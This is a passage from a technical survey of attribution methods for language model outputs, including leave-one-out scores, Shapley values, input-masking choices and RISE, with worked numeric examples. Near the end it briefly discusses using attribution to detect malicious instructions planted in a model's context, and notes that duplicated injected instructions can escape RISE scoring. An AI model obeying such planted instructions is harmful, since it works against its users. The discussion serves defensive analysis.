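Even sources that make their mistakes independently can fail the condition, because "not Tuesday" covers several days. Suppose the other four weekdays are equally likely. When the meeting is on Thursday, each source wrongly says Tuesday one time in five because of a misread abbreviation. When it is on Monday, Wednesday or Friday, neither source ever says Tuesday. If the meeting is not on Tuesday, each source then has a 0.05 chance of saying Tuesday. The chance that both do is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.01, four times the 0.0025 that independence would give. Comparing Tuesday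 with Thursday alone avoids the problem. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues build explanations from similarly narrow comparisons, such as first explaining why a diagnosis is viral and not bacterial, and then why it is flu and not another virus.

They handle related evidence by conditioning in sequence. The weight of the second source then takes the first one into account:

total weight = log [ P(A | F) / P(A | not F) ] + log [ P(B | A, F) / P(B | A, not F) ]

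This is the chain rule again, so it holds even when the inputs aren't independent. If a forwarded copy comes after the original, it correctly gets a weight of zero. But if the copy comes first, it gets the full 1.79 and the original gets zero. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that the order can affect the values, and suggest choosing one that fits known independences between the inputs, or else a random order or one sorted by the size of the weights.

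Bayes' rule turns each term back into a change in log-odds. So when the probabilities come from a single joint distribution, conditioning in sequence gives the same split as revealing the sources one at a time. In the committee example, the split is again 1.79 and 1.79.

The two routes require different calculations. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues start from P(evidence | answer), which most classifiers don't provide, so they fit a separate model to estimate it. When that is too difficult, they use the naive Bayes assumption. They tested the method on tabular data, not text. With a language model, a researcher can get P(answer | evidence) directly by forced scoring, then subtract to find the changes in log-odds.

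Weight of evidence remains uncommon in research on explanations. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) names four earlier uses. The paper uses it to check other methods by measuring how strongly repeated runs of a method support the claim that certain inputs matter.

### Models that do not follow Bayes' rule

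The weights can also fail to add because of the model. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested twelve models from four families in more than ten million trials. In the arithmetic trials, a user or a calculator proposed an answer to a problem, and the model then gave its own. Kawada and Kellis had already measured the probability the model assigned to the proposed answer without the proposal.

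They describe the effect with the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, the proposed one and an alternative:

log-ratio after the message = w × log-ratio before + shift from the message

Bayes' rule requires w = 1, which means the model keeps its earlier preference in full and adds the new evidence. In the arithmetic trials, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 for all nine models tested, so a message both added evidence and weakened the model's earlier preference.

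Under the fitted formula, two messages in a row that support the same answer add less than the sum of their separate effects, and the later one has more weight. Suppose both answers start out equally probable, w is 0.4, and the two messages have shifts of 2 and 1. The log-ratio ends at 0.4 × 2 + 1 = 1.8 if the stronger message comes first, and at 0.4 × 1 + 2 = 2.4 if it comes last. Under Bayes' rule, with independent messages, it ends at 3 in either order. Kawada and Kellis report that both effects appeared when they gave the models evidence in sequence.

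Order here means order in the prompt, so the two cases are different inputs with different totals. The committee example departs from Bayes' rule in the other direction. Its joint effect is larger than the sum, which this formula does not produce. A remainder on the log-odds scale is weak evidence that two sources are related, because a model with w below 1 leaves a remainder even when the sources are independent.

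### Mixtures of sources

Contributions can add up in plain probability if exactly one source produces the fragment. Let z stand for that source. The probability that the model uses z and writes y is P(z) × P(y | z). The possible values of z exclude one another and cover every case, so the law of total probability gives

P(y) = sum over all sources z of P(z) × P(y | z)

Each source's contribution is its term in the sum. The terms are never negative, add up to the output's full probability, and don't depend on the order in which the sources are considered. They are measured from zero rather than from the model's score without sources, so anything the model knows by itself must be listed as a separate source.

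Models with this structure are called mixture models. One example is the pointer-generator network, which See, Liu and Manning introduced for summarising news articles in *Get To The Point* (2017). At every step it either generates a word from its vocabulary, with probability g, or copies a word from the input. The copying probabilities come from its attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to 1 over the words of the input:

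P(word) = g × P_vocabulary(word) + (1 − g) × sum of the attention weights on every copy of the word in the input

Suppose g is 0.3 and the vocabulary gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.10. The attention weights on "Tuesday" are 0.6 in source A and 0.2 in source B. The three terms, which all come from a single pass of the network, are 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 for the vocabulary, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for A and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for B. They add up to a probability of 0.59 for "Tuesday".

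These terms show where the network copied the word from, but not what the probability would be without a source. If A were missing, its attention weight might move to the same word in B, raising the weight there to 0.8. The probability would still be 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59, so A would have a leave-one-out score of zero despite its contribution of 0.42. The vocabulary's 0.03 also depends on the input, because the network has read both sources before it calculates g and P_vocabulary.

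RAG-Token, one of two models that Lewis, Perez and colleagues presented in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), applies the same law to whole documents. A search component gives each retrieved document a probability. The language model reads the question with one document at a time, and the system averages the resulting predictions for each token:

P(next token) = sum over documents z of P(z | question) × P(next token | question, z, earlier output)

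If the search component gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, the probability in the committee example is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.34. A contributes 0.28 and B contributes 0.06. RAG-Token can use a different document for each token and multiplies the averages, so for a longer fragment this split applies only token by token. The other model, RAG-Sequence, uses one document for the entire answer, so the probability of a whole answer is also a sum over documents.

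An ordinary transformer, the design behind current language models, has no variable like z for its input. It processes A and B as one text, and every layer mixes information from different positions before a single softmax produces the probabilities. Attention weights can't serve as P(z), though they may look like it. Each attention head in every layer has its own set, and the weights average internal vectors instead of predictions, so there is no matching P(y | z) to multiply them by.

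The law of total probability applies to the tokens that the model writes. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives an example in which a model first writes one of two tokens, each with probability 0.5. The correct answer has a probability of 0.9 after one token and 0.1 after the other, so its overall probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. This split is valid because the model draws only one of the two tokens, whereas it never draws one of its input documents.

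A researcher could turn a transformer into a mixture by running it once per document and taking a weighted average of the output probabilities, as RAG-Token does. The split would then be exact for the averaged system but wrong for the original model, which gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.80 when both sources are in its input. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so no weighting of the 0.40 from source A alone and the 0.20 from source B alone can reach 0.80.

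## How a part of the input is taken away

In the committee example, the probability of "Tuesday" fell from 0.80 to 0.40 without source B, but the second figure depends on what the model reads in B's place. Suppose the input contains the sentence "The committee meets the day after the Monday briefing", and we want to remove the word "Monday". There are five common ways to do it:

| Method | What the model reads | Question it answers |
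|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "the day after the briefing" | What would the model predict from the shorter text? |
| Mask token | A special token in place of "Monday" | What would it predict if the input marked this word as unknown? |
| Neutral replacement | Padding, a vector of zeros or an unrelated word in place of "Monday" | What would it predict if this position held nothing useful? |
| Attention masking | The full text, with "Monday" hidden from every other position | What would it predict if no other position could read this word? |
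| Averaging | The sentence with "Monday", "Wednesday", "Friday" and so on in turn | What would it predict, on average, over the words that fit here? |

### Deletion and shifted positions

Deleting part of the input leaves an ordinary prompt, so this method needs no access to the model's internals. It suits whole documents, because researchers usually want to know what the model would have answered if the search engine had not returned one of them.

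Deletion works less well for single words. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of removing "is" from "This movie is great", which leaves the ungrammatical "This movie great". Deletion can also create a new claim. Removing "not" from "The committee does not meet on Monday" reverses its meaning, and the change in the score then measures the effect of the opposite statement.

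Deleting text also shifts everything after it. If a 500-token source B lies between source A and the question, deleting B brings A 500 tokens closer to the answer. Cífka and Liutkus found that a token's effect tends to shrink with distance, so deleting B may also increase A's influence. The remaining text may also split into different tokens. For these two reasons, *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) masks attention instead of deleting text.

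An unchanged score is also hard to interpret, because the model may have used a sentence even if removing it doesn't change the output. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a hindsight bias in removal methods. The paper's alternative is to train a small additional model to decide, from the main model's internal layers, which tokens the main model doesn't need.

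### Mask tokens and neutral replacements

A mask token stands for an unknown word only in a model trained to use it that way. Such models include BERT, an older model trained to fill in blanks, and diffusion language models, which learn to restore masked tokens anywhere in a text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as its reference point for a diffusion language model, and points out that models which predict text from left to right have no trained equivalent. Those models aren't trained on zero vectors or padding either.

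*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in a large language model's input with a mask token, and argues that this removes a word's meaning without making the input unfamiliar. That is plausible for a model trained with the mask token, but a left-to-right model is not trained with it and so has not learned what it means. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) left masking out of their tests of left-to-right models because it produced degenerate outputs.

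*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses an extreme case to show why unfamiliar input matters. Suppose we train BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explain each result by masking the word. Each score is the model's output for the word minus its output for a lone mask token. No training example contained that token, so the amount subtracted, which is the same for every word, depends largely on chance factors such as the model's random starting weights.

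Neutral replacements have the same weakness. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), a classifier rated the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with padding lowered this to 0.890, which would make the comma look important, but replacing it with "a" gave 0.977.

Some fillers have effects of their own. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) avoids using the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text as fillers, because they can act as attention sinks, positions that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain. The paper ran its main comparison of attribution methods first with zero vectors and then with padding. With padding, one of its own methods came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so its main conclusion still held.

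PIZZA, a software library from Leap, can delete a token, replace it with a fixed token, or replace it with a similar one. The last option tests whether the word mattered more than a near-synonym would have. In one example, GPT-3.5, an older model, answered a puzzle that ended with "Answer in 1 word". The token "word" received a score of 0.31, among the highest in the prompt. Part of that score may reflect damage to the instruction, since "Answer in 1" is hard to follow.

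### Hiding text from attention

In a transformer, information passes from one position to another only through attention. Attention masking sets the weight on the removed tokens to zero and rescales the other weights so that they still add up to 1. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows that masking a token in every head and layer is equivalent to deleting it while the other tokens keep their position numbers. Ordinary deletion shifts the positions of later tokens, so if the remaining text splits into the same tokens, any difference between the results of masking and deletion comes from that shift. The paper also allows a token to be partly hidden.

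The equivalence fails if masking applies only at the position that predicts the fragment. Suppose source A is "The meeting is on Tuesday. See you then." The model's internal vector for "then" may already contain the day, so masking "Tuesday" at the predicting position doesn't remove that information. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* masks attention in this way and acknowledges that it is an approximation.

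Removing a word also redirects attention to the remaining words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) separates this effect from the loss of the word's content by setting some of the input vectors to zero and running the model in two ways. In one, the model recalculates its attention weights for the altered input, which shows what it could do without the word, including any use it makes of another mention of the same fact. In the other, the model keeps the attention weights from the original run, so the output changes mainly because content is missing, and the change is closer to what the word supplied in that run.

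### How far the methods disagree

Hase and colleagues compared all five methods on BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, after training them to classify short texts. Each method removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. They took a smaller fall in accuracy as a sign that the altered text was less unfamiliar to the model. Attention masking and the mask token did best. Deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than attention masking, and zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. Averaging was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method, but this may have little to do with unnatural text, because filling most positions of a film review with plausible words can easily produce a different review.

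They then trained the classifiers on shortened texts as well as complete ones. The differences between methods almost vanished, and accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average. Retraining is of little use for explaining an existing language model, because it produces a different model.

More recently, Basu and Chakraborty tested seven left-to-right models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens ranked as most important using the model's attention weights, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts. They counted how often keeping these tokens preserved the prediction better than keeping a random 20%.

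For Llama 3.2 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the marked tokens won 86.4% of the comparisons under deletion, which suggests a good explanation, but 42.6% under replacement, which suggests one worse than chance. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. Most differences between the two methods were small, with a median of 1.7 points on short texts. But in 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, the choice of method determined whether the explanation passed the threshold for positive evidence. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher figure, probably because deleting four fifths of a review leaves little coherent text.

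Comparisons of attribution methods can also mislead when one method removes more text than another. Huang and Chan describe a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. A method whose scores average 0.6 keeps about 60% of the text, while one with an average of 0.3 keeps about 30%, so the first can look better simply because it keeps more text. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share.

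### Averaging over plausible words

Kim and colleagues proposed averaging over replacement words to keep every altered text natural. For each word, they used BERT to predict which words could stand in its place, ran the classifier with each candidate, and averaged the results, weighted by BERT's probabilities. In film reviews, neutral words, which should not matter, received an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when zeros replaced them.

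Their main test replaced the highest-scoring words with BERT's suggestions and recorded how fast the prediction weakened. Averaging beat two kinds of neutral replacement. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, objected that this test alters the text the same way the method does. When they deleted the words instead, plain deletion came first of four methods and averaging last. In tests that retrained the classifier on the altered texts, they found no evidence that averaging was better than deletion, but natural replacements improved another method, LIME, which removes about half the words at once.

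Their second objection is that averaging gives a score near zero to any word that BERT predicts with near certainty. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98. The average then consists almost entirely of the original sentence, so "stepping" gets a score near zero. The score stayed near zero even after Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones. These experiments used classifiers from before the current generation of language models, but the objection applies to any model because it follows from the arithmetic of averaging.

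### The probabilistic attribution score

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues apply averaging to left-to-right language models in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, a paper from May 2026. They take the weights from the model under study, so they don't need BERT. For a response r and one token of the prompt, the score is

A = log [ P(r | full prompt) / D ]

Here D is the probability of the response when the token's position still exists but its content is unknown. By the law of total probability, D is an average over every token t in the vocabulary:

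D = sum over t of P(r | before, t, after) × P(t | before, after)

"Before" and "after" are the parts of the prompt on either side of the gap. Forced scoring gives the first factor. The second is a problem, because a left-to-right model predicts a token only from the text before it. Bayes' rule rewrites it using probabilities that the model does provide:

P(t | before, after) = P(t | before) × P(after | before, t) / sum over s of [ P(s | before) × P(after | before, s) ]

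The denominator sums over the same vocabulary so that the weights add up to 1. P(t | before) is an ordinary next-token probability. P(after | before, t) is the product of the next-token probabilities for the rest of the prompt once t fills the gap.

Take the gap at "Monday" in "The committee meets the day after the Monday briefing", and let the response be "Tuesday". Suppose that only three candidates have weights worth counting:

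| Candidate | Probability given the text before | Probability of the text after | Product | Weight | Probability of "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Wednesday | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Friday | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

D is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.45. The score is log₂(0.8 / 0.45), or 0.83 bits.

The paper's formula for the average contains P(t | before) twice when written out as a whole fraction. The derivation yields this factor only once, so the repetition is probably a misprint. With the extra factor, "Monday" would score 2.82 bits instead of 0.83, and a token with no effect on the response would still get a positive score.

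### Decisive but predictable tokens

Suppose the surrounding text makes "Monday" almost certain, with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, while the probabilities of "Tuesday" stay the same. D rises to 0.786, and the score falls to about 0.03 bits. Yet replacing "Monday" with "Friday" would still cut the probability of "Tuesday" from 0.8 to 0.1.

D includes a term for the original token, so D can't be smaller than that token's weight times P(r | full prompt). A therefore can't exceed log(1 / weight of the original token). This limit is 1 bit for a weight of 0.5 and 0.03 bits for a weight of 0.98, however strongly the response depends on the token. Negative scores have no corresponding limit. They occur when the other candidates make the response more probable on average than the original token does.

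A low score correctly shows that the word adds little information to the rest of the prompt, but it doesn't show that the output is independent of the word. *Finding Structure in Language Models* describes an alternative that draws replacements without regard to the surrounding text. If the three days had equal weights, D would be 0.33 and "Monday" would score 1.26 bits in both cases. The drawback is that the model would be given sentences that people are unlikely to write.

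The scores also may not add up to the total effect of the prompt, because each one measures the effect of a single token with all the others in place. If the prompt mentions the Monday briefing twice, each mention makes the other predictable, so both can score near zero even though the model would have no information about the day without them.

### The cost of averaging

The exact method removes each prompt token in turn and runs the model once for every vocabulary token that could fill the gap. Each run gives the probabilities of both the text after the gap and the response. A 30-token prompt and a 50,000-token vocabulary therefore require 1.5 million runs, while deleting each token in turn requires 31, including the run on the full prompt. A two-token gap has 2.5 billion possible replacements, so the exact method is infeasible for a sentence or a document.

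Shilpika and colleagues suggest restricting the sum to the most probable tokens. Pham and colleagues did this with BERT, whose ten best candidates covered 81% to 92% of the probability on average, and they reached the same conclusions with a longer list. But BERT ranks its candidates using the text on both sides of the gap. Without much more computation, a left-to-right model can rank them only by the text before the gap, which could exclude a word that the later text makes likely.

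### Eight small models and seven prompts

Shilpika and colleagues calculated the scores for eight models that are small by current standards, with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They used seven short prompts adapted from benchmarks, including one with a false premise, "What year did Albert Einstein visit Mars?" For each model and prompt, they fixed a response by either taking the most probable token at every step or choosing the most frequent of 500 sampled responses.

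They compared their scores with those from five other attribution methods on six of the models, and report that theirs were better or only slightly worse in most cases. Their deletion test replaced tokens instead of deleting them, so the bias that Pham and colleagues identified may have helped their method.

In a more direct check, each of the most likely candidates was put into the prompt, and the model wrote a new response. Replacing tokens with scores far from zero, positive or negative, produced more varied responses, while replacing tokens with scores near zero more often led to the original response. This supports the score as a measure of sensitivity to plausible changes, at least for these prompts.

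How the models split words into tokens also affected the results. The label "Question", a single token, received high scores, while "Passage", which the models split into two tokens, received lower ones. The limit derived above probably explains the difference, since part of a word usually makes the rest easy to guess.

Shilpika and colleagues gave a Llama model with about 1.2 billion parameters a passage about the Cassini space probe and a question about the probe's launch date. The model gave the right year, but repeated it in stray quotation marks and then began to analyse the grammar of "the sentence". The token "age", the second half of the label "Passage" in the prompt, had a negative score, and the model's top candidate for that position was "entence". The researchers therefore changed the label to "Sentence", and the model gave a clear answer before it returned to grammar. The nonsense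 label "Passentence" had the same effect.

They infer that prompts labelled "Passage" and "Question" were rare in the model's training data. A simpler explanation is that the fixed response already contained the word "sentence", so a label resembling that word would make the response more probable. They explain the model's odd preference for "in" over the question mark after "When was the Cassini launched" in much the same way. The model's response began with "1997?", which continues the version with "in" more naturally.

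### Contextual entropy and training convergence

The entropy of the candidates' weights, the sum of −w × log w, also measures how predictable a token is. It is zero when only one token fits and largest when every token fits equally well. Shilpika and colleagues calculate this contextual entropy twice, first from the rest of the prompt and then with the response added. In the worked example, adding the response "Tuesday" raises the weight of "Monday" from 0.50 to 0.89 and lowers the entropy from 1.49 to 0.61 bits. The logarithm of 0.89 / 0.50 is again 0.83 bits, because the score is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the response, calculated from a single joint distribution.

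In the experiments, adding the response almost always lowered the entropy, and it fell more for tokens with higher scores. Tokens with scores near zero mostly had low entropy, except in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the two oldest models, where many tokens were hard to predict but had no effect on the response. Shilpika and colleagues call these noise tokens. They argue that a well-trained model should have few of them in a reasonable prompt, and that a large number indicates poor training convergence, meaning the model has not fully learned the distribution of its training text.

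Part of this pattern follows from the definition of the score. A token that the surrounding text makes nearly certain can't have a high positive score, whether or not the model is well trained. The argument about noise tokens is also doubtful, because ordinary text contains many unpredictable, irrelevant details. In one of the prompts, a hiker packs a tent, boots, a warm jacket and food, then feels something at the top of a mountain. Even a perfect model couldn't guess the jacket from the rest of the text, and swapping it for a raincoat would hardly change how the hiker feels.

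The sample can't show whether convergence, or how well a model learned, explains why two models differ from the other six, because they also differ in age, training data and vocabulary. GPT-2 is also far smaller than the rest, and most of the newer models had extra training to follow instructions. Seven prompts are too few to show how common noise tokens are in general. Shilpika and colleagues did not compare the number of noise tokens with an independent measure of convergence, such as prediction error on unseen text. They plan to apply the scores to versions of a model saved during training, which would be a better test because the design and vocabulary would stay the same while the amount of training changed.

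## Credit for single parts and the problem of repeated information

In the committee example, "Tuesday" has a probability of 0.10 with neither source, 0.40 with only A, 0.20 with only B and 0.80 with both. The leave-one-out score and the Shapley value are two common rules for turning these four values into one number per source, and they can give very different numbers when sources repeat each other.

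### Leave-one-out scores

The leave-one-out score of an input part is the fall in the fragment's score when only that part is missing:

leave-one-out score of i = v(all) − v(all except i)

Removing A lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.20, so A scores 0.60. Removing B instead lowers it to 0.40, so B scores 0.40. The scores add up to 1.00, although the two sources together raised the probability by only 0.70. The extra 0.30 is counted twice because that part of the increase appears only when both sources are present, so removing either one eliminates it. *llmSHAP* gives an extreme case, in which two parts have no effect separately but together raise the score from 0 to 1. Each part is then credited with 1, so the total is 2 for an effect of 1.

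The sum can also be too small. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) point out in *MaxShapley* that leave-one-out scores give too little credit to sources with the same evidence, because removing just one of them may barely change the result.

### The Shapley value

Revealing the sources one at a time gives contributions with the right total, but they depend on the order. The Shapley value averages a part's contribution over all possible orders. For n parts, the formula is

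φ(i) = sum over every set S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of parts in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. With three parts i, j and k, for example, i comes first in a third of the orders, last in a third, after only j in a sixth, and after only k in a sixth.

The committee example has two orders:

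| Order | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B, then A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

On the log-odds scale, the Shapley values are 2.28 for A and 1.30 for B. On the log-probability scale, they are 2 bits for A and 1 bit for B, which is what each part contributes whichever is added first.

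### What the four conditions ask of text

Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953 to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions for every possible value function.

Efficiency requires the contributions to add up to v(all) − v(none), which makes them an additive split. This sum is guaranteed only if each partial prompt has one fixed score, as it does under forced scoring. *llmSHAP* examines what happens when the model writes a new answer for every comparison. The same partial prompt enters the calculation with a plus sign in one comparison and a minus sign in another, and the two random results may not cancel. Averaging several answers per comparison reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. Storing one result for each partial prompt and reusing it restores the exact total, but makes the model look less random than it is.

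Symmetry requires two parts to receive equal contributions if they have the same effect in every combination. Two copies of a sentence may not have the same effect, because their positions differ. If the copies are adjacent, deleting either one leaves the same prompt. But if a long document separates them, deleting the first leaves the copy nearer the question, while deleting the second leaves the one farther away, and the model may respond differently.

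Under the null-player condition, a part gets zero credit if it never changes the score, whichever other parts are present. Few pieces of text meet this condition exactly, because deleting even an irrelevant sentence usually changes the probabilities slightly. A copy of a useful sentence does not meet it even approximately, because the copy raises the score when the original is missing.

Additivity requires that when one score is the sum of two others, each part's contribution to that score equals the sum of its contributions to the other two. *llmSHAP* leaves this condition aside because it never combines scores, but the condition is relevant to log-probabilities because a phrase's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) also uses additivity, calculating contributions to an answer's correctness and to its faithfulness separately and then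 adding them.

Additivity is a condition on the rule for dividing credit, not on the value function, and the Shapley value satisfies it however strongly the documents interact. In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) misread it as requiring that the score of two groups of documents together equal the sum of their separate scores. Since documents interact, they conclude that the Shapley value loses its guarantees.

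The committee example shows how the four conditions determine the answer for two sources. The rise over the baseline consists of 0.30 whenever A is present, 0.10 whenever B is present, and another 0.30 only when both are. Efficiency and the null-player condition assign the first amount to A and the second to B. The sources are interchangeable for the third amount, so symmetry gives each 0.15. By additivity, these credits sum to 0.45 for A and 0.25 for B. The same procedure works for any number of parts.

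The conditions require the joint effect to be divided equally, and no measurement of the model can confirm that this division is right. Someone who thinks A should get more of the joint effect because A has a stronger effect alone can accept all four probabilities but is rejecting one of the conditions.

### Two copies of one message

Now suppose A and B are identical messages. The probability of "Tuesday" is 0.10 with neither and 0.80 with one or both, so the log-probability rises by log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Removing just one copy changes nothing, so both leave-one-out scores are zero. The Shapley value gives each copy 1.5 bits, the average of the 3 bits it contributes when it comes first and the zero it contributes when it comes second. Revealing the copies in order gives 3 bits to the first and zero to the second.

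It helps to compare this case with its opposite, in which neither source has any effect alone and both together raise the probability to 0.80:

| | Identical sources | Sources that only work together |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with one source | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Shapley value of each | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Revealed in order | 3, then 0 bits | 0, then 3 bits |

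Leave-one-out scores measure whether a source is necessary, meaning whether the answer would have been less probable if that source alone had been missing. Each of the identical messages scores zero because the other remains when it is removed. Together they still matter, since deleting both would lower the probability to 0.10.

Shapley values are suited to sharing credit for a joint result. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces a model's output to texts in a long context, proves that the texts involved all have Shapley values above zero, whether any one of them is enough to produce the output or the model needs all of them. Shapley values are therefore useful for finding every text involved. But they are the same in both columns of the table, so a Shapley value of 1.5 bits can't show whether a source is replaceable or indispensable. Distinguishing the two cases requires a separate measure of the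 sources' joint effect.

A sequential split is appropriate when the question depends on the order. If a program retrieves A and then pays to retrieve B, the second purchase should be judged by what B added to A, which is zero.

Sharing credit among copies can make a repeated message rank below a source that contributes less. Suppose ten copies of a message together multiply the probability by 8, and a different source always doubles it. Each copy gets 0.3 bits and the other source gets 1 bit. A list sorted by Shapley value would put the other source first, although the repeated message accounts for three of the four bits.

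Repetition can also affect payments based on the scores. Patel and colleagues want to use Shapley values to pay publishers whose pages contribute to answers from AI search engines. If two publishers supply the same fact on one page each, they share the credit equally. If one of them posts the fact on three pages and each page counts as a separate part, that publisher gets three quarters of the credit. Counting all of a publisher's pages as one part would restore equal shares.

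Their own method measures support for the answer instead of a fragment's probability. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. For each point, a set of sources gets the rating of its best source, weighted by the point's importance. If two sources have ratings of 0.9 and 0.6 for a point, they split the first 0.6 equally and the better source gets the remaining 0.3, so their shares are 0.6 and 0.3. These shares are the exact Shapley values of the ratings. A source gets credit for supporting the answer even if the model that wrote the answer didn't rely on it.

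### Overlapping documents in practice

Parts of an input often repeat information, and exact duplicates are the simplest case. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap, so treating them as independent is unrealistic.

Nematov and colleagues tested whether the two rules find the documents that matter most together. They used 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries, with ten documents each. Five of the documents could help answer the question, four were on the right topic but didn't help, and one was irrelevant. The value function was the log-probability of the model's original response. For each question, they removed every possible pair of documents in turn and noted which removal lowered this value most.

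Across three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the two documents with the highest Shapley values matched, on average, 73% to 80% of the pair whose removal did the most damage. For leave-one-out scores, the figure was 57% to 62%. The gap remained for removals of three, four or five documents. Overlap could explain part of it, because two documents with the same fact can each have a leave-one-out score of zero and still be the most damaging pair to lose. The test removes documents together, so it doesn't show that leave-one-out scores are wrong about the effect of removing a single document.

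### RISE and information given the rest

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repeating a statement should not increase its total credit. Their method, RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation), scores a part by the information it adds when the rest of the context is known:

information added by i = I(part i; output | all other parts)

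RISE(i) = information added by i / sum of the information added by every part

I stands for conditional mutual information. It is the average, over many inputs and outputs, of

log [ p(output | full context) / p(output | context without part i) ]

For one input and one output, this logarithm is the leave-one-out score in log-probability, provided that deleting the part is a fair substitute for not knowing its content. RISE therefore resembles an averaged leave-one-out score, rescaled so that the parts' shares add up to 1. Like the shares in CAGE, these shares do not divide a fragment's score into amounts that sum to it.

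Mutual information is an average over a distribution of inputs, which a single fixed prompt doesn't supply. Suppose that across many prompts the secretary's message names one of five weekdays with equal probability, and the model always answers with that day. The message and the answer then share log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information. Within a single prompt that names Tuesday, the message doesn't vary, so the mutual information is zero, however strongly the model's answer depends on the message.

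Sengupta and colleagues estimate the information from a set of prompts or generation steps, so the result depends on that set. It describes how much the model relies on average on a part of a given kind, such as the first retrieved document, not how much one message affected one answer. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses mutual information in a more suitable setting. It compares search components over a batch of queries, and the scores they give to pieces of text vary across the batch. The measure describes how useful the components are in general, and a component that is redundant given another has zero conditional information.

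### Two claims that conflict

Sengupta and colleagues show that two exact duplicates both get a RISE score of zero. They also claim, without proof, that adding redundant text leaves the scores of all the original parts unchanged. The two claims can't both be true in general. Suppose source A adds 3 bits and an unrelated source D adds 1 bit, so their RISE scores are 0.75 and 0.25. A copy of A is redundant because it adds nothing to a context that already contains A. But once the copy is included, A adds nothing either, so the scores become 0 for A, 0 for the copy and 1 for D.

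The chain rule for mutual information shows exactly how much A loses. Let R be the rest of the context, T the output and A′ the added text. The information that A and A′ provide together can be written in two ways:

I(A, A′; T | R) = I(A; T | R) + I(A′; T | R, A)

I(A, A′; T | R) = I(A′; T | R) + I(A; T | R, A′)

Redundancy means that the last term of the first line is zero. Setting the lines equal then gives

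I(A; T | R, A′) = I(A; T | R) − I(A′; T | R)

So the information credited to A falls by whatever A′ would provide if A were missing. It stays the same only when A′ can't substitute for A, for example because A′ is unrelated to the answer. Copies and paraphrases, which RISE is meant to handle, can substitute for A, so they lower its credit.

The paper's introductory example has the same problem. Person A tells someone to turn left, person B repeats the advice, and person C says to turn right. The person turns left. Sengupta and colleagues want A to get most of the credit, with B and C near zero. Under their formula A also gets zero, because B's advice remains when A's is removed, so no one is credited with the left turn. Scoring A and B as one part would avoid this, and the paper's appendix defines such a group score.

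These zeros are a problem for one proposed use of the scores, detecting malicious instructions hidden in a model's context. If an attacker planted the same instruction twice, both copies would score zero, even if the instruction controlled the output. Shapley values would divide the effect between the copies, giving each a nonzero score.

### The redundancy experiments

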